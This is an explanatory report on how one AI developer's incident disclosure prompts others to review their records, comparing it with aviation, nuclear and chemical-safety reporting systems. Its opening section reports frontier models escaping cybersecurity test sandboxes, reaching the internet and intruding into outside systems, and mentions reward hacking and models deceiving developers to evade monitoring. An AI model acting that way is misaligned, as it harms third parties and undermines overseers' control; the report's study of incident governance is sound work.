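# How one AI developer's incident disclosure leads others to review their own systems

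## What an incident disclosure is and how it reaches other developers

An incident disclosure is a public account of something that went wrong with an AI system, or with the way a developer built or tested one. Developers here are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They train and test their models by similar methods, so a fault that one developer finds may also exist unnoticed at another. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic began searching its old test records two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions that Anthropic found in this search. The search was a retrospective review, which means a search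 of past records for a fault that was unknown when they were made.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or the process of building or testing it, caused harm or broke a safety rule. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a model escapes a closed test environment but damages nothing, the event is both a near miss and an incident, because it broke a safety rule. A hazard is a condition that makes such events possible, such as a test machine left connected to the internet by mistake.

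Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange these as stages. A hazard becomes a "situation" once the system comes into contact with the outside world. A situation can lead to an event, which is either a near miss or a harm event. In the test machine example, the open connection is the hazard, and a model at work on that machine is the situation. If the model tries to log in to a stranger's server and fails, that is a near miss, but if it gets in and copies customer data, that is a harm event.

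Other publications define these terms differently. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm an "AI hazard". The OECD's term therefore includes what most people would call a near miss, whereas Wei and Heim use "hazard" for something that is not an event.

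Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared definitions of an incident and found that most policy-oriented ones, including that of the EU's AI Act, require harm that has already happened. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, mostly does the same, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, formally accepts "near harm", but *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes it as containing tangible harms from deployed systems and excluding near misses.

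Older fields do not agree on what counts as an incident either. The US aviation rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) uses "accident" for death, serious injury or substantial damage, and "incident" for any lesser occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". For American hospitals, the federal research agency AHRQ counts an event as an incident if it reached the patient, harmed or not, and as a near miss if it did not. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a nurse who hands a patient the wrong medicine, which the patient recognises and refuses to take, and classifies this as an incident. Under AHRQ's definition, it is an incident only if handing over the medicine counts as "reaching" the patient. A rule that requires harm would not count the event at all.

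The definition of an incident determines how much there is to learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI, but if they are, a system that collects only harmful incidents would miss most of the evidence.

### How developers train and test models, and what the records hold

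A developer first trains a model on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader, usually a piece of software or another model, scores the attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever earned a high score more likely next time. The task, its tools and its grader are together called an environment. A well-known weakness of this method is that if a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, training reinforces that behaviour. A mistake in the information the grader receives or in what it rewards can therefore change a model's behaviour without anyone intending it.

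Testing uses similar tasks, but the score is used only to measure the model, not to change it. An evaluation run is one attempt by a model at one test task. Since some tests call for dangerous skills, the model works in a sandbox, a computing environment that should keep its actions from reaching outside systems. A common cybersecurity test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers often run these tests without the safeguards in customers' versions because they want to know what the underlying model can do. This is reasonable if the sandbox is sound, but if it has a hole, the model may follow its instruction to attack against a real target.

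Each run leaves a transcript, which is the main thing a retrospective review searches. The transcript alternates between the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, and its actions, recorded as the commands it issued and the replies it received. The commands and replies are fairly strong evidence of what happened, stronger than the reasoning. In a follow-up assessment in September 2026, Anthropic called the reasoning a useful but imperfect tool, since models do not always state everything that bears on their actions. A reviewer who searches only for admissions in the reasoning will miss a model that took the same action without mentioning it.

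### Six steps from one failure to a repair elsewhere

For one developer's failure to lead to a repair at another, someone must detect the fault, and the developer must disclose it. A second developer must then recognize that it may share the fault, search its own records, disclose what it finds and fix the cause. Even modest failure rates at each of these six steps compound quickly. For illustration, if each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). Real steps are not independent, since a developer that monitors its models well probably also searches its records well.

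Detecting incidents requires records and a person or program to check them. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of that year's incidents, note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the training or test runs behind two of its reported cases. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident in the company's July account had gone undetected for roughly three months. Automatic monitors are also not enough on their own. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

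A developer that knows of a fault may still keep quiet about it. Wei and Heim find that companies and individuals commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting, and competition between AI developers is a further motive. A developer may also publish a disclosure that is too vague to use. If it reports only that "a model behaved unexpectedly during testing", engineers at another company don't know what to search for. They need to know what kind of environment the model was in, what it did, and which control failed.

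A developer may not recognise a fault it shares with another, because its own version may look different. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's used an internet connection that should not have been there. A search for OpenAI's exact flaw would probably have found nothing at Anthropic, which found its own fault by asking more broadly whether any model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. A developer that reads a rival's account and sees that its own software is different could easily stop there, and little compels it to go further. The reporting duties that Sidhu and colleagues compare begin with a qualifying incident, so a fault at another company does not trigger them, and Anthropic's post could only encourage other developers to do similar reviews.

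A search can also fail because the logs don't exist or omit the part that matters. Wei and Heim warn that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep less documentation, which would undermine a later review. Where records do survive, there are usually too many for people to read, so developers use AI models to read them, and the models can miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, for example, overlooked a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth incident. A thorough search also takes time. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's statement that its review of agent logs "will take months to complete".

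Once the second developer has its results, it has the same reasons to stay silent as the first. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the organisation running the system also controls the record, the labels and the timing. A developer that searched carefully and found no fault has little reason to publish that, but if it doesn't, outsiders cannot tell it apart from one that never looked. Lemieux and Abouzeid want contained cases counted alongside failures, partly because the number of incidents means little without the number of runs.

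The repair may be the least visible step. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after its July findings and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A pause stops the immediate danger but does not fix the cause, which can be a contractor's set-up or what training rewarded. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies this as a general gap and calls for clearer links between incident reports and specific measures to reduce the risk.

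### Four ways of making a failure known

Public disclosure reaches everyone at once, including developers that the disclosing company would not have thought to warn. It also reaches journalists, plaintiffs and attackers, so companies tend to withhold the technical detail that other developers most need.

A confidential report to a third party avoids some of that. The recipient might be an independent evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which concerns models that developers use inside their own companies, recommends pairing a high-level public summary with fuller non-public reports to evaluators or regulators. But a confidential report helps other developers only if the recipient passes the lesson on. The recipient can de-identify the report first by removing details that show who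 reported the event or where it happened. This is hard because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a distinctive failure may reveal which developer it came from.

The law can require a developer to report an incident to a regulator, but only if the incident meets the law's definition of reportable. Lemieux and Abouzeid tentatively read California's definition as excluding nearly all the 2026 incidents they studied. Even when a developer files a report, what anyone else learns from it depends on what the regulator is allowed to publish.

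Private warnings between companies can be quick and technical. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that signed an agreement to share such information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the agreement's three categories as exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A training accident that involves no attacker and no alarming new capability doesn't fit these categories well, and the Institute found it unclear how members use the agreement. Wei and Heim also raise the unsettled question of how competition law treats rivals that exchange safety information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a permanent body for sharing warnings, modelled on the information sharing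 and analysis centres that companies in other industries use to warn each other about cyberattacks.

Public incident databases depend largely on press coverage and volunteers, so they do not fill the gap. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of the main databases and found that both relied on voluntary submissions and offered no incentive to submit. Four named contributors had supplied about half the entries in the AI Incident Database.

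### Privilege, immunity and safe harbour

Three kinds of legal protection bear on whether a developer looks for faults and speaks about them.

Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain material from being demanded or used in court. Suppose a tenant tells her lawyer that she left the stove on before a fire. If her landlord sues her, he cannot make the lawyer repeat the conversation, but he can still ask her about the stove or prove the fact by other means. For a developer, a lawyer's analysis of an incident might be privileged, while the transcripts of the original runs probably would not be. Such protection seems to matter to the people who file reports. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to submit incident reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit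 obtains the other's documents.

Immunity is a promise not to penalise someone for an event if they report it under set conditions. For example, a school might promise not to punish pupils for drinking if they fetch an adult for a dangerously drunk friend. The promise usually binds only the person or organisation that makes it. A regulator's promise not to fine a developer does not prevent a lawsuit by a company whose servers the developer's model broke into.

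A safe harbour is a legal provision that reduces penalties for those who report early and candidly. For example, a taxpayer who discovers undeclared income and reports it before the tax office asks may still owe the tax, but with a smaller penalty. A safe harbour gives a developer little reason to disclose a fault it had no duty to find or report, because there is no penalty to reduce.

All three encourage candour by giving up some power to punish, and victims and regulators may reasonably object to that. Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of fines deters the voluntary reports that learning depends on. They suggest that a government that wants both may have to build separate systems.

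## Near-miss reporting in aviation and nuclear power since 1974

Since 1976, American aviation has had one agency collect reports of mistakes and another punish violations. This arrangement followed a crash in December 1974. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly crashed on the same approach.

### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was flying to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds stopped landings there. The crew diverted through cloud and turbulence to Dulles, west of the city. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles from the airport, and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took 1,800 feet from the chart as the lowest permitted altitude, and the first officer began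 to descend.

The 1,800-foot minimum applied only closer to the airport. Further out the minimum was 3,400 feet, which appeared on the chart's overhead view but not on its side view. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down, discussed it with the crew and decided that the clearance allowed 1,800 feet anyway. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, some 25 miles from Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

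In October a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach. The NTSB did not name the airline, but *Boeing 727-231*, a later account of the crash by the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identifies it as United. That crew also descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, but landed safely and discovered the error only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. The ground there rises almost to 1,800 feet, and the TWA aircraft had dropped a little below that altitude, so a fairly small difference in height may have separated the near miss from the crash.

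United's internal process worked rather well. In January 1974 the airline had started a programme that let pilots report incidents anonymously, and it had promised not to punish anyone on the basis of a report. The October crew used the programme. The airline investigated, asked several other pilots to read the chart (all read it correctly) and sent every crew a notice. The notice warned that "cleared for approach" generally left the crew responsible for their own altitude, and told pilots to check the other minimums before descending.

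Accounts differ on how widely United shared the warning. According to the FAA, United did not report the event outside its own system, although it did contact the FAA's control tower at Dulles. In *Secret is safe*, an Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) magazine article, Linda Connell, a former director of the reporting system that followed the crash, recalls that United had told the FAA and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". The accident report helps reconcile the two accounts. United's representative spoke to the tower and came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles and watch the flights on radar when they had time. United then decided that it did not need to make a formal recommendation to the FAA. Six weeks later a controller cleared the TWA flight at 44 miles, so the tower did not follow the informal understanding,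 if it had shared it at all.

There was no channel for sending the details to TWA. In its account, the FAA concludes that wider distribution might have prevented the crash, which is plausible but not certain, because TWA already knew of the general problem. In July 1970 it had written to the FAA that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December and cancelled the notice the following June. But in 1974 TWA's pilots did not know that a competent crew had just misread this chart at this airport.

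Witnesses told the NTSB that fear of punishment also kept pilots and controllers from reporting unsafe conditions. The witnesses asked for a reporting system with immunity.

### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself, in a programme launched on 30 April 1975, but pilots were unlikely to report their errors to an agency that could suspend their licences. Connell says in the AOPA article that the programme received no reports in its first six months, and that the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, told the FAA that people would not use the system if the agency received the reports.

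The union proposed NASA, which also does aviation research. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its Ames Research Center already employed specialists in human error. NASA's *Half a Million Incident Reports Later* (2001) explains that the agency had its own reason to accept, because the reports would give its researchers data they could not get elsewhere. The FAA and NASA signed an agreement in August 1975, less than four months after the FAA launched its program. The FAA therefore seems to have given up on receiving reports itself before the six months in Connell's account had passed.

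The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA funds it and grants reporters limited immunity from penalties, and NASA runs it. Anyone can report, including mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators.

### How NASA removes a reporter's identity

Each report has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens after the report arrives:

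1. Staff stamp it with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. They look for urgent hazards and group reports that concern the same event.
2. If the account is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter. This is possible only because the report is confidential and not anonymous at this stage.
3. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
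4. Analysts remove other identifying details, code the report by type of event and cause, and destroy the original.

A selection of the finished reports, about 7 per cent of the total according to AOPA, goes into a public database. An airport may appear there as "ZZZ". De-identification can remove details an engineer needs, because those details can also identify the reporter. Until 1995 NASA even removed the make and model of the aircraft, according to background notes the FAA publishes with its copy of the database.

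NASA tells prospective reporters that the analysts and managers who handle their reports may not have continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA says that confidentiality has never failed under NASA's management.

### What the immunity covers

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current statement of the rules, offers two protections that are easy to confuse. One concerns evidence: the FAA may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement case, unless the report describes an accident or a crime. The other concerns the penalty. If the FAA learns of a violation from some other source, such as its own controllers, it can still pursue the case and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

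- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that showed a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in an earlier enforcement case within the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

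Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and levels off 1,000 feet too high, and a controller notices. If the pilot files a report in time and meets the other conditions, the FAA may record a violation but will waive the penalty, so she keeps her licence and pays no fine. If she files three weeks later, she can lose the waiver, though the FAA still cannot use what she wrote. The waiver would not apply if she had climbed too high on purpose to save fuel. It binds only the FAA, so her airline could still discipline her under its own rules.

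The most important exclusion is for accidents. NASA sends accident reports to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. The protection therefore covers only honest mistakes that did not lead to an accident. The FAA justifies the waiver by saying that filing a report shows a "constructive attitude", which it expects to help prevent future violations.

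Some people certainly file to protect themselves, and the receipt makes that easy. Connell calls it a myth that most do, and says about 42 per cent of reports don't involve rule-breaking. That leaves more than half that do, so the incentive to file for self-protection probably matters a good deal.

### How alerts go out

When a report points to a continuing hazard, NASA sends a de-identified message to an organisation that can fix it. It sends urgent messages as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. In 2023, one notice concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. An airport representative replied that the area met the standards, but that staff would enlarge the painted "X" on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. Another notice led the FAA to find that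 two of its charts showed the same holding pattern in different directions.

These recipients acted by choice, because NASA cannot order anyone to fix anything. Connell writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the system neither monitors nor demands corrective action, and treats this restraint as part of what keeps it neutral. If reporters came to see NASA as a second regulator, they might stop submitting reports.

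By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. The number of reports has grown from about 400 a month in the early years to generally more than 10,000 a month now. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew permission to collect the reports, puts the processing contract at about $3 million a year and the expected volume at up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, which comes to about $24 a report.

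Most reports now reach NASA indirectly. By the filing's estimate, 107,100 of the 126,000 will come from airlines forwarding reports that their employees made in-house. NASA's model has also spread to American railways and to aviation authorities abroad, and a trial scheme for AI in Singapore is inspired by aviation.

### Airline programmes and the effect on safety

Many later programmes descend from United's 1974 programme. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to their own airline, and a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides what to do about each report. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) lists these programmes and NASA's system among the main sources of information on events that accident records miss. Unlike NASA, they can directly change the airline's training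 or procedures. Air traffic controllers later got a similar programme.

Government and industry then pooled the results. Their joint Commercial Aviation Safety Team uses safety data to identify risks and develop remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* says that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". A government paper on the website of the American road safety agency (NHTSA, 2016) repeats the figure and says that voluntary reporting contributed significantly. Neither source separates the effect of reporting from that of better aircraft.

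The aftermath of TWA 514 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety measures. Besides setting up a reporting system, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are getting too close to the ground. It also changed its procedures so that controllers state an altitude restriction with the kind of approach clearance the flight had received. By the FAA's account, crashes in which crews fly a working aircraft into the ground later fell from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. The FAA mainly credits the warning device and its successors.

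Specific changes are better evidence for the reporting system. NASA says reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity, including casual conversation, during critical phases of flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents such changes prevented. Researchers have tested statistically whether airlines learn from one another's failures, but those studies do not isolate the effect of this system.

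### What voluntary reports cannot show

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of the people involved report them. Suppose 1,000 pilots misread a chart one year and 5 per cent report it, and the next year 500 misread it and 20 per cent report it. Reports would double from 50 to 100 even though the number of misreadings fell by half.

When air traffic controllers got their own reporting programme, their share of the reports NASA received rose from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit. The programme had made reporting easier, so the rise is not evidence that controllers were making ten times as many errors.

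Each report also reflects what one person saw or remembers. The FAA warns that nobody investigates the reports outside the alert process, and that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. It therefore advises against using the database to measure trends or the relative frequency of events, and recommends it for finding hazards that deserve a closer look. One good report can be enough to identify a confusing chart, but the database cannot show how often pilots misread it or whether this year is safer than last.

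Even a large number of reports is of little use unless someone looks for patterns in them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 390 a month, when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. According to FlightGlobal, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time.

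Fifty years after TWA 514, the FAA received warnings but still did not act in time. NTSB staff later said, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, that the FAA had largely examined the encounters one by one for rule violations and had not asked whether the route itself was dangerous. FAA staff also feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. The NTSB's official probable cause included the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and available data.

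### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power had a case similar to TWA's. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape. The operators were misled by their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply when the reactor needed it. The plant was running at low power, they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same error at higher power could uncover the fuel, and urged the company to send operators new instructions. The company had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. Its operators made the same mistake at nearly full power, and about half the core melted.

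John Kemeny's presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident described this history in its 1979 report and called on the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities had a strong motive to agree, because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees named his 1994 study of the industry *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every American nuclear operator belongs to it. Plants report their equipment failures and errors to INPO, whose staff identify events that could recur elsewhere and send the lessons to all members. For the most serious events, INPO issues a Significant Operating Experience Report with numbered recommendations that each plant must address.

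INPO then checks whether plants have acted on the reports, a step that NASA deliberately omits. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants spends about two weeks at each site. The team watches people work, compares the plant with industry standards and examines how it responded to earlier recommendations. A plant that filed a report away without changing anything has to explain why to people who run similar reactors.

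INPO cannot fine a plant or close it, so it relies on embarrassment and insurance premiums. It grades each plant and presents the results to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant must face other executives whose businesses it puts at risk. The grades also affect the premiums a utility pays to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described both mechanisms in its 2011 report and recommended that the offshore oil industry create a similar body.

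Peer pressure has worked best when a regulator has backed it. Rees recounts how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then sent the utility's leaders a scathing assessment, and its top executives left in 1988. It is hard to say how much INPO would have achieved without the shutdown.

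### How one plant's fault becomes a question for all

When a failure at one plant raises a question, the NRC can also require every plant's operator to answer it, including operators that have had no incident. It issues a bulletin that describes the problem and sets a deadline for each operator to report what it has found and what it plans to do. Under section 50.54(f) of its rules, the NRC can require written answers under oath and use them to decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence.

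Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, became the best-known test of this power. Early in 2001, inspectors at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina, found cracks running around the metal tubes through which control rods pass into the reactor. If a crack went all the way round, the tube could break off and coolant would pour out. In August the NRC sent Bulletin 2001-01 to the operators of all 69 American pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Oconee, and gave them 30 days to reply. The NRC ranked the plants by how likely they were to have cracks. Operators of plants in the high-risk group had to justify any plan to delay inspection beyond the end of the year.

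Davis-Besse was in that group. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown in the spring of 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant sooner, but then accepted a compromise date of 16 February. The inspection found cracked tubes, and in early March, during repairs, workers discovered a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Boric acid from years of coolant leaks had eaten through some six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back the pressurised coolant.

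The bulletin was about cracks, but the search turned up an unexpected cavity. Within two weeks the NRC issued another, Bulletin 2002-01, which gave the same group of operators 15 days to report on the condition of their reactor lids. None reported comparable damage, so the NRC could treat the cavity as one plant's failure rather than a sign that dozens of reactors were in danger. In February 2003 it ordered operators to inspect the lids regularly.

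The case also shows that a company may answer compulsory questions falsely. FirstEnergy's replies to the 2001 bulletin misdescribed the plant's earlier inspections and helped persuade the NRC to allow the delay. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

The hazard was already known. The NRC had written to operators about boric acid corrosion in 1988, and French inspectors had found cracks in similar tubes in 1991. The NRC's task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage was preventable, and that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from elsewhere. INPO's regular evaluations had not prevented the damage either.

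### The argument over secrecy

INPO does not publish its plant evaluations or grades. Critics object that people who live near a reactor cannot find out what the industry's own experts think of it, and that outsiders cannot judge whether the peer pressure works. The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, sued in the 1980s to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. INPO had given the agency the reports voluntarily, on condition that it not release them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, finding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company gives it voluntarily if the company would not normally make it public.

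INPO replies that plant staff speak more freely to visiting colleagues if their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that a chief executive can accept a bad grade more easily in private. INPO's defenders add that the NRC publishes the results of its own inspections, and that NRC staff can read INPO's evaluations at the plants.

This defence is stronger for private review combined with a public regulator than for private review alone. The bulletins on Davis-Besse, the operators' answers, the task force's findings and the court records are all public, so outsiders can reconstruct in detail how the NRC failed there, but they cannot do the same for INPO.

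## Chemical accident investigation in the United States since 1990

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board, investigates accidents at chemical plants and refineries. It is nearly the opposite of INPO, because it publishes its findings and names the company but cannot make anyone act on them. Some recent bills propose an investigation board for AI.

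### A board that cannot fine or regulate

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990, six years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to the U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, Congress modeled the board on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate transport companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) kept the power to make rules and fine chemical companies.

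Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990. In 1995 the Clinton administration decided to leave accident investigation to EPA and OSHA, and Congress did not fund the board until late 1997. It opened in January 1998.

The Chemical Safety Board is still very small. Its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) lists 42 staff and a budget of $14.4 million, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's. The President appoints up to five members, who need Senate confirmation and serve five-year terms. Only two seats are filled.

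The main reason to keep investigation separate from regulation is that the regulator's own rules or inspections may have contributed to an accident. Congress tried to protect the Chemical Safety Board's independence in the statute reproduced in the board's *Legislative Authority*. No federal agency may review the board's reports before publication, and the board must send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time.

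### From first notice to recommendation

If an accidental chemical release kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial property damage, the plant's owner or operator must notify the board within eight hours. The board then decides whether to send a team, and usually it does not. In the fiscal year ending in September 2025, companies reported 120 incidents and the board sent investigators to six. By law, the board must investigate any release this serious, but Congress has never given it enough money to do so.

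Since January 2025 the board has published short summaries of incidents it could not visit. The first three volumes cover 81 incidents, which killed 14 people and caused more than $3.5 billion in property damage. A summary can alert other plants to a type of accident but does not replace an investigation of the cause.

When the Chemical Safety Board sends a team to an accident, the team interviews witnesses, collects company records and sends chemical samples and damaged equipment to independent laboratories, according to the board's *About the CSB*. The investigators consult managers, workers and unions, then draft findings and recommendations for the board's members to vote on. The board completed four reports in fiscal 2025, each between 365 and 465 days after the team arrived.

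The Chemical Safety Board also issues interim updates, because other plants may need the information before the final report. In May 2026 a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, burst and released about 900,000 gallons of hot, caustic liquid, killing 11 workers. Three months later the board disclosed that the company had learned in July 2025 that the tank was unfit for continued service and could fail (Chemical Safety Board, 2026). Another mill with an old tank could act on that finding right away.

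Each recommendation goes to a named recipient, which may be the company, a trade association, a union, a standards body or a regulator. The board's staff follow up on each recommendation, and the board publishes its status. EPA and the Department of Labor must answer recommendations addressed to them in writing within 180 days and give reasons for anything they decline to do.

Companies can ignore the board altogether. In 2021 an explosion at Yenkin-Majestic's resin plant in Columbus, Ohio, killed a worker. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Says Company Has Not Acted on Recommendations* (2026), the company did not answer the board's letters, including one sent after it pleaded guilty to a federal crime over the explosion.

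### The evidence bar

Under the statute, neither side in "any action or suit for damages" arising from a matter in the report may use the board's "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" about the accident, as evidence or otherwise.

The protection covers only the board's conclusions, so the underlying evidence remains available. Suppose an explosion burns a worker, and the board concludes that the company skipped maintenance on a valve. If she sues, her lawyer cannot show that conclusion to the jury. But he can demand the maintenance records, question the mechanics and hire an engineer who examines the valve and reaches the same conclusion. He can also read the board's report to learn what to ask for.

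The board's staff also cannot testify as experts. According to a federal regulation reproduced on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the board's reports may reflect their opinions, so their testimony would undermine the bar on using the board's conclusions as evidence.

The bar applies only to suits for damages, not to prosecutions or regulatory fines, and the statute gives EPA, the Department of Labor, Congress and the public access to the records the board collects. A company can ask the board to withhold material whose release would substantially harm its competitive position, but the board can still share that material with federal officials who enforce the Clean Air Act. A refinery manager who speaks candidly to the board may therefore be helping the agencies that can fine the refinery. Pilots who report to NASA get much more protection, because NASA removes their names and the FAA waives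 some penalties.

### Subpoenas and the Transocean dispute

Companies have good reasons to withhold information, so the board needs the power to compel them to provide it. It can enter the site of a serious accident, inspect records, and issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. But if a company refuses, the government has to go to court to make it comply.

Transocean challenged this power after its drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. The board issued five subpoenas from November 2010, and Transocean refused to comply fully. It argued that the board had authority only over stationary sources of pollution, and that a floating rig was not one. It also pointed out that the statute bars the board from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB is authorised to investigate.

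A federal district court ordered Transocean to comply in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the order by two votes to one in September 2014, nearly four years after the first subpoena. The majority reasoned that the rig was stationary because it was holding its position over the well, and that the board was investigating the escape of gas and the explosion, which it could do even though an oil spill followed. The board published the last volumes of its report in April 2016, six years after the explosion.

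A later dispute arose from a near miss in February 2015, when an explosion at Exxon Mobil's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a huge piece of debris close to a tank of hydrofluoric acid. The tank did not leak, but the acid can kill people well beyond a refinery's fence. Exxon resisted some of the board's questions about the acid as irrelevant to the explosion, but in 2019 an appeals court upheld the board's right to ask them. The board can therefore examine what nearly happened during an accident, and it may also study a hazard before any accident. The statute requires it to investigate even a release that did little harm, if the release could have caused substantial property damage or a number of deaths or injuries among the public.

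### A reporting rule thirty years late

Under the 1990 law, the board also had to write a rule requiring companies to report accidents. The board asked for public comments on a possible rule in 2009 and then abandoned the effort. Without a rule, it learned of accidents mainly from the news and the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills.

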